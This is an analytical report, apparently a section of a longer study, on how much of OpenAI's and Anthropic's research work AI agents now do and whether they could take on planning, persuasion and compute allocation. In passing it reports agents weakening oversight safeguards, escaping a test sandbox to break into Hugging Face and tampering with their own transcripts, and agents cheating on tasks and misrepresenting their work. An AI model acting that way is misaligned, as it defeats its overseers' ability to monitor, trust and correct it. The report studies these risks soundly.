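OpenAI's agents now run for more hours than its researchers work, but hardly any of what the agents write is high-level planning. OpenAI published both findings on 6 September 2026 and updated its measurements in November. Anthropic has released several studies of its own staff, so most of the evidence comes from companies measuring themselves. These companies have found it much easier to count code and experiments than decisions.

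### Hours, tokens and interventions

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the count includes agents that researchers start and any subagents that those agents start, and that it comes to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. Four agents left running during a two-hour meeting add up to a full agent-workday, even if all four are stuck.

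The ratio was below one until June. By October the average researcher's agents ran for 5.7 workdays a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Use varied widely among researchers. In August the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects, so the figures cover some of the staff who do the most organizational work.

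OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the categories of Epoch AI's task list and measured it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and OpenAI also saw notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained "a minimal fraction".

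Tokens are a poor measure of planning, though, because a plan usually takes far fewer tokens to write than code does. Suppose an agent writes a 2,000-token plan for dividing next month's chips, and then 200,000 tokens of code for one of the projects. Planning makes up about 1% of its output, even if the plan matters more to the lab. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, so its researchers probably don't ask agents for many such plans, but planning's share of tokens would look small even if they did.

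OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention might correct a mistake or supply a fact the agent couldn't have known, and the total doesn't separate the two.

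The classifier's results cover only tasks whose outcome it could determine. That probably excludes a lot of organizational work, since nobody can tell at the end of a session whether, for example, a project deserved the chips it was allocated.

OpenAI reported in November that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without any help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These rates aren't directly comparable with September's because OpenAI had updated its method. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, in which case better models explain only part of the rise.

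EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. Agents are therefore already fairly good at monitoring, which took up much of the GPT-4.5 team's time. After an agent spots a problem, somebody still has to decide whether to stop a run that occupies thousands of chips.

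OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute, though respondents may have overstated what they would give up because the choice was hypothetical. A team of ten that lost four people would have 15 pairs of colleagues instead of 45, so agents could reduce the need for coordination without doing any of it themselves.

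### Fewer questions for colleagues

Agents seem to have replaced some contact between colleagues. OpenAI found that the number of new posts per day has fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Attendance also declined in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

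That evidence is circumstantial, because more reliable infrastructure would also lead to fewer questions. But Anthropic's staff describe the same change. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It found that people now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee said that junior staff asked them questions less often, and was sad to need colleagues less.

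If an agent can explain the code, a new engineer takes up less of everyone's time, which reduces one of the delays behind Brooks's law. Agents can also make the remaining meetings more useful. An Anthropic engineer said that building something, scheduling meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, and could now be done in a couple of hours with colleagues in the room.

The help that agents have replaced was the easiest part of coordination because the people involved wanted the same thing. A researcher whose script keeps crashing and the colleague she asks for help both want it to work. But if two teams want the same chips, an agent can't make either team want fewer, even if it has complete information about the cluster.

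Some of the lost contact may have made those harder conversations easier. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, one employee remembers work as "a gift economy of small favors between humans". Each favour created a little debt and a little mutual awareness. Claude is faster but creates no debt. A researcher who has spent a year fixing other people's scripts has colleagues who know her judgment and might support her when she proposes something odd. If agents fix the scripts, she may have to persuade near-strangers. Neither company seems to have measured whether this is happening.

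### What Anthropic's staff still do themselves

In the 2025 study, staff said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They consistently kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organization. The result is old, since Anthropic's best models at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Many staff already said the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept was shifting. Over six months, designing and planning code had grown from 1% to 10% of their use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

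By the following June, Anthropic was delegating much more to AI systems. The company describes how an employee's work changes with experience. A new engineer fixes a fault that someone else has specified. Later she gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and chooses her own method. At the most senior levels, she decides what the team should build next quarter.

Claude can now do a lot of the middle kind of work. In May 2026 it succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that the same work would have taken a person two to three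 days.

Even in that case, someone had already chosen the crashes as the problem to work on. Anthropic says Claude still has large gaps in its judgment when choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

A research project that Anthropic published in April has the same limitation. The company gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. They recovered 97% of the possible improvement, compared with about 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The research was impressive, but people had done most of the organizational work before it began. They chose the problem and decided how to score it,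 and nobody had to adapt another project to the result.

Anthropic later estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, which resembles level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings and weights each task by the human time it takes, so it has much the same problem as OpenAI's token count. Anthropic describes setting direction as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction were 5%, Claude could lead the other 95% while people still made every decision about direction.

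Anthropic surveyed 18 staff for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The weaknesses they identified reportedly included managing its own work on a week-long task and understanding the organization's priorities. Both are close to what this report calls organizational work.

A survey of 18 people can't show how common a problem is, since each answer is worth almost six percentage points. Anthropic had used an even smaller survey, of 16 staff, to support its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, reviewed the report and thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the questions' framing and level of detail. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In one METR study,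 experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

These objections count most against using a survey to estimate productivity or rule out a danger. They matter less for a list of weaknesses, because one observant colleague can notice a real one. METR has since run a larger survey that asks people how they divide their time among activities and how much they use AI for each (METR, 2026). A lab that asked its managers the same questions would learn a good deal about organizational work.

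### Faster research with people still in charge

If people still choose the direction, they could in principle slow everything else down, but the best outside evidence suggests that they haven't yet done so at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

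In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. So a lab could approach the level of automation it worries about while its staff still decide what to work on.

The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Different analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In addition, a lab can get better at well-defined tasks without getting better at choosing between projects.

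OpenAI's data give some reason for doubt. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher's agents and chatbots wrote more than 50 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025. In September OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since it began counting. But Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in the forum series *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the November charts show experiments per researcher nearly levelling off while token use kept climbing, and took this as evidence against METR's conclusion.

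A shortage of chips could explain the levelling off, since an agent can write an experiment in minutes but still has to wait for chips to run it on. In that case, the people who allocate compute have more proposals to choose from but no more chips to give out. Researchers may also be running fewer but better experiments, or larger ones, and the number of experiments isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

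### Skill, context, authority and permission

People may still do the organizational work because agents lack the skill to do it well. Agents may instead have the skill but lack context, meaning facts that colleagues know but nobody has told the agent. They may also lack authority, because teams wouldn't accept their decisions, or permission, because the lab doesn't let them act.

Permission is the easiest of these to recognise. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude evidently had the skill and the context, and needed only the engineer's approval. Labs have good reasons to keep requiring approval. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

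Missing context can look like missing skill. An engineer in Anthropic's 2025 study called this the "cold start problem". The engineer knew a lot about how the team's code worked that Claude wouldn't know by default, and found it quicker to do the job than to explain it. Missing context could also partly explain why Claude is weak at understanding organizational priorities. A brilliant new employee wouldn't know the priorities on the first morning either, but would learn a good deal about them from meetings and lunches by the end of the week.

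A lab can give agents its roadmap, its meeting notes and the history of its failed projects. It will have more trouble giving them what nobody writes down, such as which team exaggerates its results or which researcher will leave if she doesn't get more chips.

Authority, by contrast, depends on how people respond. Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki rank OpenAI's projects, and teams that lose out mostly accept the result, perhaps grudgingly. If an agent produced the same ranking, those teams might appeal to Chen, who would then have to go through the 300 projects anyway. Managers who expect this have little reason to ask an agent for a ranking, however good it would be.

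The differences matter for forecasts because a lab could remove some of these obstacles quickly. Its leaders can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon, and they could probably supply most of the missing context within months. If the agents lack skill, the lab has to wait for better models. To find out which obstacle is holding the agents back, a lab could give its leaders and a model the same descriptions of past projects, ask both to rank them, and compare the rankings with how the projects turned out. OpenAI and Anthropic have the records to do this, but neither seems to have published such a test.

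### Tests of judgment

Anthropic has tested Claude on a smaller task, choosing the next step in an investigation. Its staff found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher took a detour that sent the work off course. They showed various Claude models only what came before the detour and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

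Since Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, a score of 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than researchers. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative. Even so, deciding what to try in the next hour is very different from deciding which of 300 projects to fund, partly because a bad choice about the next hour shows up much sooner.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the funding decision by testing whether AI can predict which of two competing ideas from published papers performed better in experiments. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on thousands of such pairs and let it search earlier papers. On ideas about language processing, their system chose correctly 64.4% of the time, while human experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. On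 the full set of test pairs, the system reached 77%. But o3, one of the strongest models then available, did no better than chance without the special training.

So at least one part of research taste can be learned from records of what worked. Frontier labs have far better records than anyone else, including records of unpublished failures. But a lab's leaders also have to weigh factors the test leaves out, such as how much compute an idea needs and whether it would clash with other changes to the model. Even the best available predictions may be poor. If only 2% of brilliant-looking ideas work, as Noam Shazeer estimated, a lab has to run many experiments however good its researchers' taste is.

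In interviews for the November update, OpenAI's researchers criticized their agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pre-training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

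Language models also tend to favour their own output when they judge several pieces of work, so a model acting as research director could keep funding its own projects.

### Tests of persuasion

In short conversations with strangers, AI systems are already very persuasive. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take an online quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to steer their answers. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude got more people to follow its advice than the human persuaders did, both when it argued for the right answer and when it argued for a wrong one.

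*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments on political opinions, with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy.

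Winning support inside a lab is harder in some ways than changing a stranger's mind about a policy. Colleagues know the subject, can ask for an experiment, and will remember next year who was wrong. Unlike the stranger, they also have something to lose by agreeing. Neither study shows that an AI could persuade a team to give up its chips.

Persuasiveness may not be the skill that helps a lab. Hunter Lightman's case for reasoning models was valuable because it wouldn't have persuaded anyone if the method had failed, whereas Claude's arguments in the quiz were persuasive even for wrong answers. A research director who knew this, and knew that models tend to prefer their own work, might sensibly ignore an agent's arguments and ask for the test results.

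## Would AI researchers still need to persuade, bargain and coordinate?

How much persuasion, bargaining and coordination would remain in a lab staffed by AI systems depends on what they are for. They serve at least four purposes: pooling information that different people hold, rationing compute, managing conflicts of interest, and making someone answerable for the outcome. A research director who asks an agent for test results instead of arguments relies less on persuasion, but she still has to decide whose tests get compute.

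### What the work is for

Nobody at a lab knows everything that matters to a decision. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) traces this problem to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge a society needs is always scattered in pieces that often contradict each other. The GPT-4.5 engineers faced a small version of the problem when several apparently unrelated symptoms turned out to have one cause. AI researchers would face it too, because an agent that has spent a week on a bug knows things that a copy of the same model working elsewhere doesn't. Agents can share what they know faster than people can, but reading takes computing time, and they can't all read everything.

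Compute would probably become scarcer relative to ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one frontier lab's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Labs now employ thousands. Millions of researchers could propose vastly more projects than the 300 that OpenAI's leaders used to rank, but the number of chips wouldn't have grown in proportion. The lab would also have to ration the compute its AI researchers use to think, because a chip can't run a researcher and an experiment at the same time.

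Conflicts of interest are more likely to disappear. Many disputes in today's labs are about careers and credit, but an AI agent has no salary to protect and can't resign to found a startup.

Holding someone accountable partly serves people outside the lab. If a lab releases a dangerous model, its board, regulators and the courts will look for someone who made the decision, can explain it and has something to lose. Firing an AI agent is not much of a penalty if the lab can start another copy a minute later. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report where they use AI systems in high-stakes research decisions and how they oversee those systems. A company would presumably have to name a person responsible for that report.

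### Workers who want the same thing

Economists have a theory of organizations whose members have no conflicting interests. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began his analysis of organizations with this simple kind, which he called a team. He and Roy Radner developed the idea into a 1972 book, which defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006). Few of the groups that labs call teams would meet this definition. Even in a team that does, members make different decisions and may know different things (Radner 2018).

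In the theory, x stands for the true state of the world, which for a lab might mean which ideas really work. Member i doesn't see x. She sees only a signal, yᵢ, such as the results of her own experiments, and she follows a rule that turns the signal into an action, aᵢ. Everyone wants to make the same quantity as large as possible:

expected payoff = E[ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ)]

Here ω is the value to the whole team of those actions in that state of the world, and E means the average over all possible states. An economist can use this to find the best rules for a given arrangement of information, then see whether the team does better under a different arrangement, such as one where the people choosing the training data also see the reinforcement learning results.

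When members of a group share the same goals, giving one of them more accurate information can never lower the group's expected payoff, because she can always ignore it. This isn't guaranteed when their goals differ, since she may use what she learns against the others.

Shared goals don't ensure that a team finds its best plan, though. Suppose two groups use an old data format and would both work faster with a new one, but their systems break if only one of them switches. Both may keep the old format unless someone sets a day for them to switch together. Garicano and Prat credit the economist Kenneth Arrow with a related argument for having bosses: exchanging information takes time and effort, so letting one person decide can take less of both than teaching everybody what they would need to know to agree. Both reasons for putting someone in charge would apply even to perfectly selfless agents.

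Marschak and Radner also used the theory to study when a team should meet. In "management by exception", members work alone until one of them sees something abnormal, and then they all pool what they know. Each meeting uses a fixed amount of resources, so the team must decide which signals are abnormal enough to justify one. If meetings used almost no resources for AI agents, their best policy would be to meet about many more things. An automated lab could therefore coordinate far more than a human one while using fewer resources to do it.

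Economists can't use the theory to work out how much less persuading, bargaining and coordinating AI researchers would need to do than human researchers. Garicano and Prat consider its main weakness to be that economists can use it to compare the benefits of many ways of sharing information, but have to get the costs from somewhere else. For human firms they can look at real organizations, but there is no frontier lab run by agents to look at.

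### Two projects and one cluster

A small example shows how much a lab could gain if everyone in it wanted the same thing. Two teams want the same cluster for a month, but it can run only one project. Each project is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to the lab, regardless of what the other is worth.

If each team cares only about getting the chips, both say "10" every time. The leaders learn nothing, choose at random, and get 6 on average.

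If the teams know what their projects are worth and report it honestly, the leaders get 10 unless both projects are worth 2, which happens a quarter of the time. The average is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 = 8.

Researchers rarely know this much in advance, so suppose they are honest but right only 75% of the time. A project its team rates highly is then worth ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 = 8 on average, and a poorly rated one is worth 4. At least one of the two projects gets a high rating three-quarters of the time, so the leaders can expect ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 4 = 7.

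Shared goals remove the overclaiming but not the uncertainty. In this example, honest teams that are right with probability q (at least one half) give the lab an average of 4 + 4q. Honest teams that are right 75% of the time raise the average from 6, the result when teams overclaim, to 7, and perfect foresight would raise it to 8. If the teams' judgment is no better than a coin toss, the average stays at 6 and their honesty adds nothing. This is plausible, since the human experts in Wen, Si and colleagues' test did about as well as chance.

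Leaders who don't trust anyone's reports can test the projects instead. If they run a small experiment on each one, and the experiments are also right 75% of the time, they average 7 even when teams always overclaim. If the teams are honest and already right 75% of the time, the same experiments raise the average only from 7 to about 7.4, assuming that the teams and the experiments make independent mistakes. An honest lab could therefore skip some of the tests that a human lab needs, though it would still want the ones that take little time or compute.

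A second opinion from another AI researcher might add less than an experiment. If both researchers are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the second opinion adds nothing, and the average stays at 7.

### Paying people to be honest

Organizations can also get honest reports from people who want different things. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) asked how the head of a firm could get its managers to behave as if they formed a team. A manager has a reason to lie when the head's decision depends partly on her report. The head could pay her only for correct decisions, but he would have to know which decisions were correct. Giving everyone a share of the profits would not require that knowledge, but a manager who decided badly would lose no more than a colleague with an equal share who decided well.

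Groves found payment rules that make honest reporting the best choice for each team without requiring the head to know anything more. When the head is dividing up a scarce resource, the rules work like prices. A simple version for the two projects would charge the winning team whatever the losing team said its project was worth. A team could then lose by misstating its project's value but could never gain. Suppose a team with a project worth 2 claims 10. If the other team also claims 10, the first team wins half the time and pays 10 for something worth 2. If the other team claims 2, the first team wins and pays 2, so it gains nothing.

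Nothing in this scheme is specific to people, so a lab could run it among agents trained to care about their own projects. It might work better with agents, because they are less likely to pool credits while their colleagues are on holiday. But Groves assumed that each unit's results depend only on its own manager's decision and the head's. That assumption fits two separate experiments but not two changes to the same model, which can clash, so neither team can say what its change is worth until someone has tried the two together. The Post-Training Frontiers team at OpenAI would therefore still have plenty to do even if everyone who came to it told the truth.

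### Would AI researchers share a goal?

Labs can run many copies of one model with the same instructions, which sounds like a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a similar case, a company that had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

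One of the five thought the company could gain a lot from better organization. In human companies, some departments do work of doubtful value for their own reasons, and information gets stuck with executives. Workers who share the same parameters might avoid both problems. But the same researcher suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that labs already manage to run. Another interviewee worried that the copies would "just create more work for each other" because they would have to review one another's code.

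The interviewer also asked how much faster work would go if the company set its priorities better. One researcher guessed 5%, one guessed 20%, and one said it didn't matter very much. Another compared it to getting rid of every bug, which they thought would make experiments 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The last guessed between 10 and 100 times. These were guesses about an imaginary company in March 2024, so an average would mean very little, but they show that people who have worked in the same few labs disagree widely about how much bad prioritization slows work.

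Identical models can also have conflicting goals. If a lab tells one agent to raise coding scores and another to protect the quality of the writing, it has recreated a dispute between two product groups. Agents can also overclaim without being ambitious. According to Chan and colleagues, the weaknesses of current systems include cheating on tasks and misrepresenting their own work, and an agent that has learned to please whoever grades it may describe a weak result as a strong one. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) reports that groups of agents behave more like groups of people as their tasks require more cooperation.

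Agents might also share a goal with each other but not with the lab. In 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The agents then tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A lab that fears a repeat may want to limit how easily its AI researchers can talk to each other, but it would lose some of the quick information-sharing that was supposed to make them a good team.

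Sameness also has a drawback. Garicano and Prat describe a result Prat published in 2002 on when a firm should hire people who see the world alike. Similar people do better when their actions have to fit together, because they tend to make matching choices, but a mixture does better when one member's action can substitute for another's. By that reasoning, copies of one model could suit a large training run, while a lab choosing among many speculative ideas to explore would want researchers that don't all have the same hunches.

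### Newman's case that projects are more than tasks

If an automated lab has to pool information, judge uncertain projects and fit work together, the AI that runs it may need abilities much broader than coding. Steve Newman makes a similar argument in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. He writes mostly about software engineering and compares two of his own projects.

In 2005 Newman and two friends spent four months (about one person-year in total) building Writely, which became Google Docs. They could hold the whole system in their heads and fixed problems as they came up. He later founded Scalyr, where a team that grew to dozens of engineers spent ten years, or roughly 100 person-years, building a system to search huge quantities of log data. There he had to look at a month of faults and find one change that would prevent a whole class of them. When the largest customer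 left, the company spent months choosing a new direction and then years carrying it out. He thinks the habits that worked at Writely would often have hindered the work at Scalyr.

In his view, people who divide a job into tasks miss this, because someone who finishes a task also understands the project slightly better. Twenty small lessons may eventually lead that person to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each task and then forgets it, nobody ever has all twenty lessons. In Marschak and Radner's terms, the agents all have the right goal, but the information never reaches anyone who could act on it.

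Newman concludes that AI won't have automated software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years. When he wrote, in late 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Reaching 100 person-years would take about 16 doublings of that task length. That would happen around the start of 2035 at one doubling every seven months, or in the early 2030s at one every four months.

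Owen (2024) had earlier interviewed eight researchers about their work for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, and they named similar obstacles. They thought AI would have to become more reliable, plan open-ended work, reason deeply and over long contexts, and cope with novelty. Six stressed the importance of communication in their work, mostly meaning informal collaboration within a project. Compute allocation came up mainly among people who worked on large experiments, one of whom painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs. Owen classed the prospects for automating compute allocation as unclear.

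The participants in those interviews predicted the order of automation better than its speed. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging. Implementation did come first, but within about two years AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. One participant had called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. In 2026, though, Anthropic's staff said that Claude did badly at work resembling open-ended planning.

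One of Newman's readers, who researches language models, gave the best answer to him. The reader wrote that an average research project lasts three or four months and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. A few, like GPT-4, take longer, but the reader considered those easy to split into smaller parts. If so, AI research at the labs may be easier to automate than large-scale software engineering. The reader expected that by 2028 AI would be able to handle projects that now take two or three people three to six months.

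Progress since then has also been faster than either of Newman's rates. By May 2026 the figure had risen from two hours to about twelve. That rise would have taken roughly ten months even if the figure had doubled every four months.

Newman and his reader seem to be describing different levels of the same lab. One researcher's test of a new data filter is a short project with a clear result. Building the model that uses the filter is a very long project. GPT-4.5, for example, took hundreds of people a year or more, which is well over 100 person-years. If an AI could do all the short projects, the lab would still have to choose among them and make the results work together.

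### Clark's case that research is mostly methodical

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, doubts that AI needs to be so versatile. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he estimates a 60% or greater chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027.

Clark argues that the field advances mostly by repeating a routine. People take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, fix it, and make it bigger again. Great ideas like the Transformer are rare, and he thinks AI systems that never had one could still improve themselves, only more slowly. He also points out that agents already manage other agents, some as directors or critics and others as engineers.

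Clark's side can also argue that some organizational work exists only because humans do the research. Epoch AI suggested, for example, that agents might not need memos. An agent could give a colleague its full working record instead. But a memo also commits its author to a claim that others can check later, and it lets a director decide without reading everything. If a lab uses a month of chip time on a bad idea and later wants to know why, it will need a record of this kind, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

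Most of Clark's evidence comes from scored tasks. On PostTrainBench, a test in which agents try to improve small language models, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the companies' own researchers. The agents did not choose the models, the goals or the amount of compute. Clark's example of management is also an easy case. An agent that creates five helpers for one job doesn't have to choose between their competing requests for a cluster, and the helpers have no earlier work to defend. Clark says that frontier models may be harder to automate than smaller ones, because they are expensive and "the product of a lot of humans working extremely hard".

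He can fairly reply that many of the benchmarks he cites looked just as limited when they appeared, and that models then improved on them enormously within a year or so. He has also said he would change his mind if no model can build its successor by the end of 2028. He would then expect the cause to be some fundamental deficiency in the current way of building AI.

Other researchers are divided along similar lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a path like Clark's, in which AI gets good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of the fifteen thought AI would come up with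 ideas easily but would find it hard to tell good ideas from bad ones, which is the skill represented by q in the two-project example.

Field and colleagues list compute, data and judgment among the obstacles to automation, but not persuasion or bargaining. The interviewees may have expected persuasion and bargaining to disappear, or may not have thought of them as part of research. Most interviewees at frontier labs saw a clear path to automation, while academics saw more obstacles. The lab staff know the work better, but their companies also tend to attract people who already believe in it.

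### People as managers, or no people at all

Clark and Newman both ask when AI could do the whole job. Under full automation, as Clark put it in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), each version of Claude could build the next "without human involvement". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic thinks partial automation is more likely, with AI continuing to speed up engineering while people stay in control of research. Partial automation makes very different demands on an AI researcher from full automation.

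Under partial automation, social skills could matter more than they do now. An AI researcher would have to explain its results to a director who has ten minutes, say honestly how sure it is, and notice when she hasn't understood. Conflicts between people would also remain. Each manager could have agents write the case for her own project, so leaders would get more proposals and better-written ones. In the two-project example, both teams would claim 10 in better-written proposals, and the lab would still get 6.

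Human decisions would also limit the speed-up. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, including one spent waiting for people to agree. Even if agents did the other nine weeks' work instantly, the project would still take a week, so the lab could work at most ten times as fast. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to respond by trying to "remove the humans, by all means".

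A lab that did so would have little use for charm, flattery or backroom deals. It would need AI systems that can judge uncertain projects, find out what other agents know, and combine changes that interact. Such systems could also do much of a manager's job in other industries, but might still be poor at sales or diplomacy. This supports part of each side's case, because automating a whole lab takes more than the routine Clark describes but less than everything people in today's labs do. It is hard to say how much more, because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, there are no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate.

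The lab would also depend much more on its agents' goals staying aligned with its own. Clark calculates that if a method for keeping a model's goals on track is 99.9% accurate, and the errors compound each time a model builds the next, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. Human labs don't rely on everyone sharing the company's aims, because rivals check each other's claims and staff complain. A lab that got rid of its internal disputes would also lose those checks and have to replace them.

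Some bargaining would continue outside the research department. A lab's leaders would still have to split its chips between research and products, and customers, investors and governments all have views on how the lab should use them. Even if AI researchers agreed with one another about everything, they would still have to ask those people for more chips.

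## How well do teams of AI agents coordinate?

In tests published in January 2026, pairs of AI agents working on the same code succeeded about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. Since then, better-organized teams have beaten the single agent, sometimes only narrowly. These results are weaker than one might expect, because AI workers ought to have several advantages over people.

### The advantages of copies

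The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case for these advantages in a January 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to what a company can do with digital workers, such as copying and merging them. He claims that firms whose workers and managers are all AIs will coordinate and improve at unprecedented speed.

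A new copy of an agent can start out knowing what the original knew, which avoids the training delays behind Brooks's law. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) adds that copies can share code and experiment logs directly and presumably won't be tempted to leave and found a competitor.

Wei Dai had already applied similar reasoning to the size of companies in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). (AGI is a hypothetical AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.) Large companies have many advantages over small ones, but the cost of coordinating human employees rises faster than their number, as Rohin Shah put it in a summary of the post, and this eventually limits a company's size. Dai argued that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, could avoid much of this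 cost and run far larger parts of the economy.

This would let a lab use many more researchers before adding more stopped being worthwhile, because each pair would have less to explain to each other and less to argue about.

### Limited attention and shared blind spots

An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each write a 100,000-token record of their day's work. If every agent read all the records, together they would read about 100 billion tokens a day. So agents mostly send each other summaries, as people do, and a summary can leave out a detail that another agent needs.

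Copies also tend to make the same choice when they should spread out. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents sent requests to two resources, A and B. A could complete six jobs and B two, so a group had to use both to finish all eight.

When the researchers showed every agent in a group the same number, 17 of 24 groups sent all their requests to A and each completed six of their eight jobs. The other seven sent nearly all their requests to B and completed between two and four. The researchers then redistributed the same 24 numbers so that the agents in each group saw nine different ones. The overall share of requests going to A hardly changed, but nine groups now completed all eight jobs. The agents were not rivals in either version. They did better with different information because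 they no longer all reacted in the same way.

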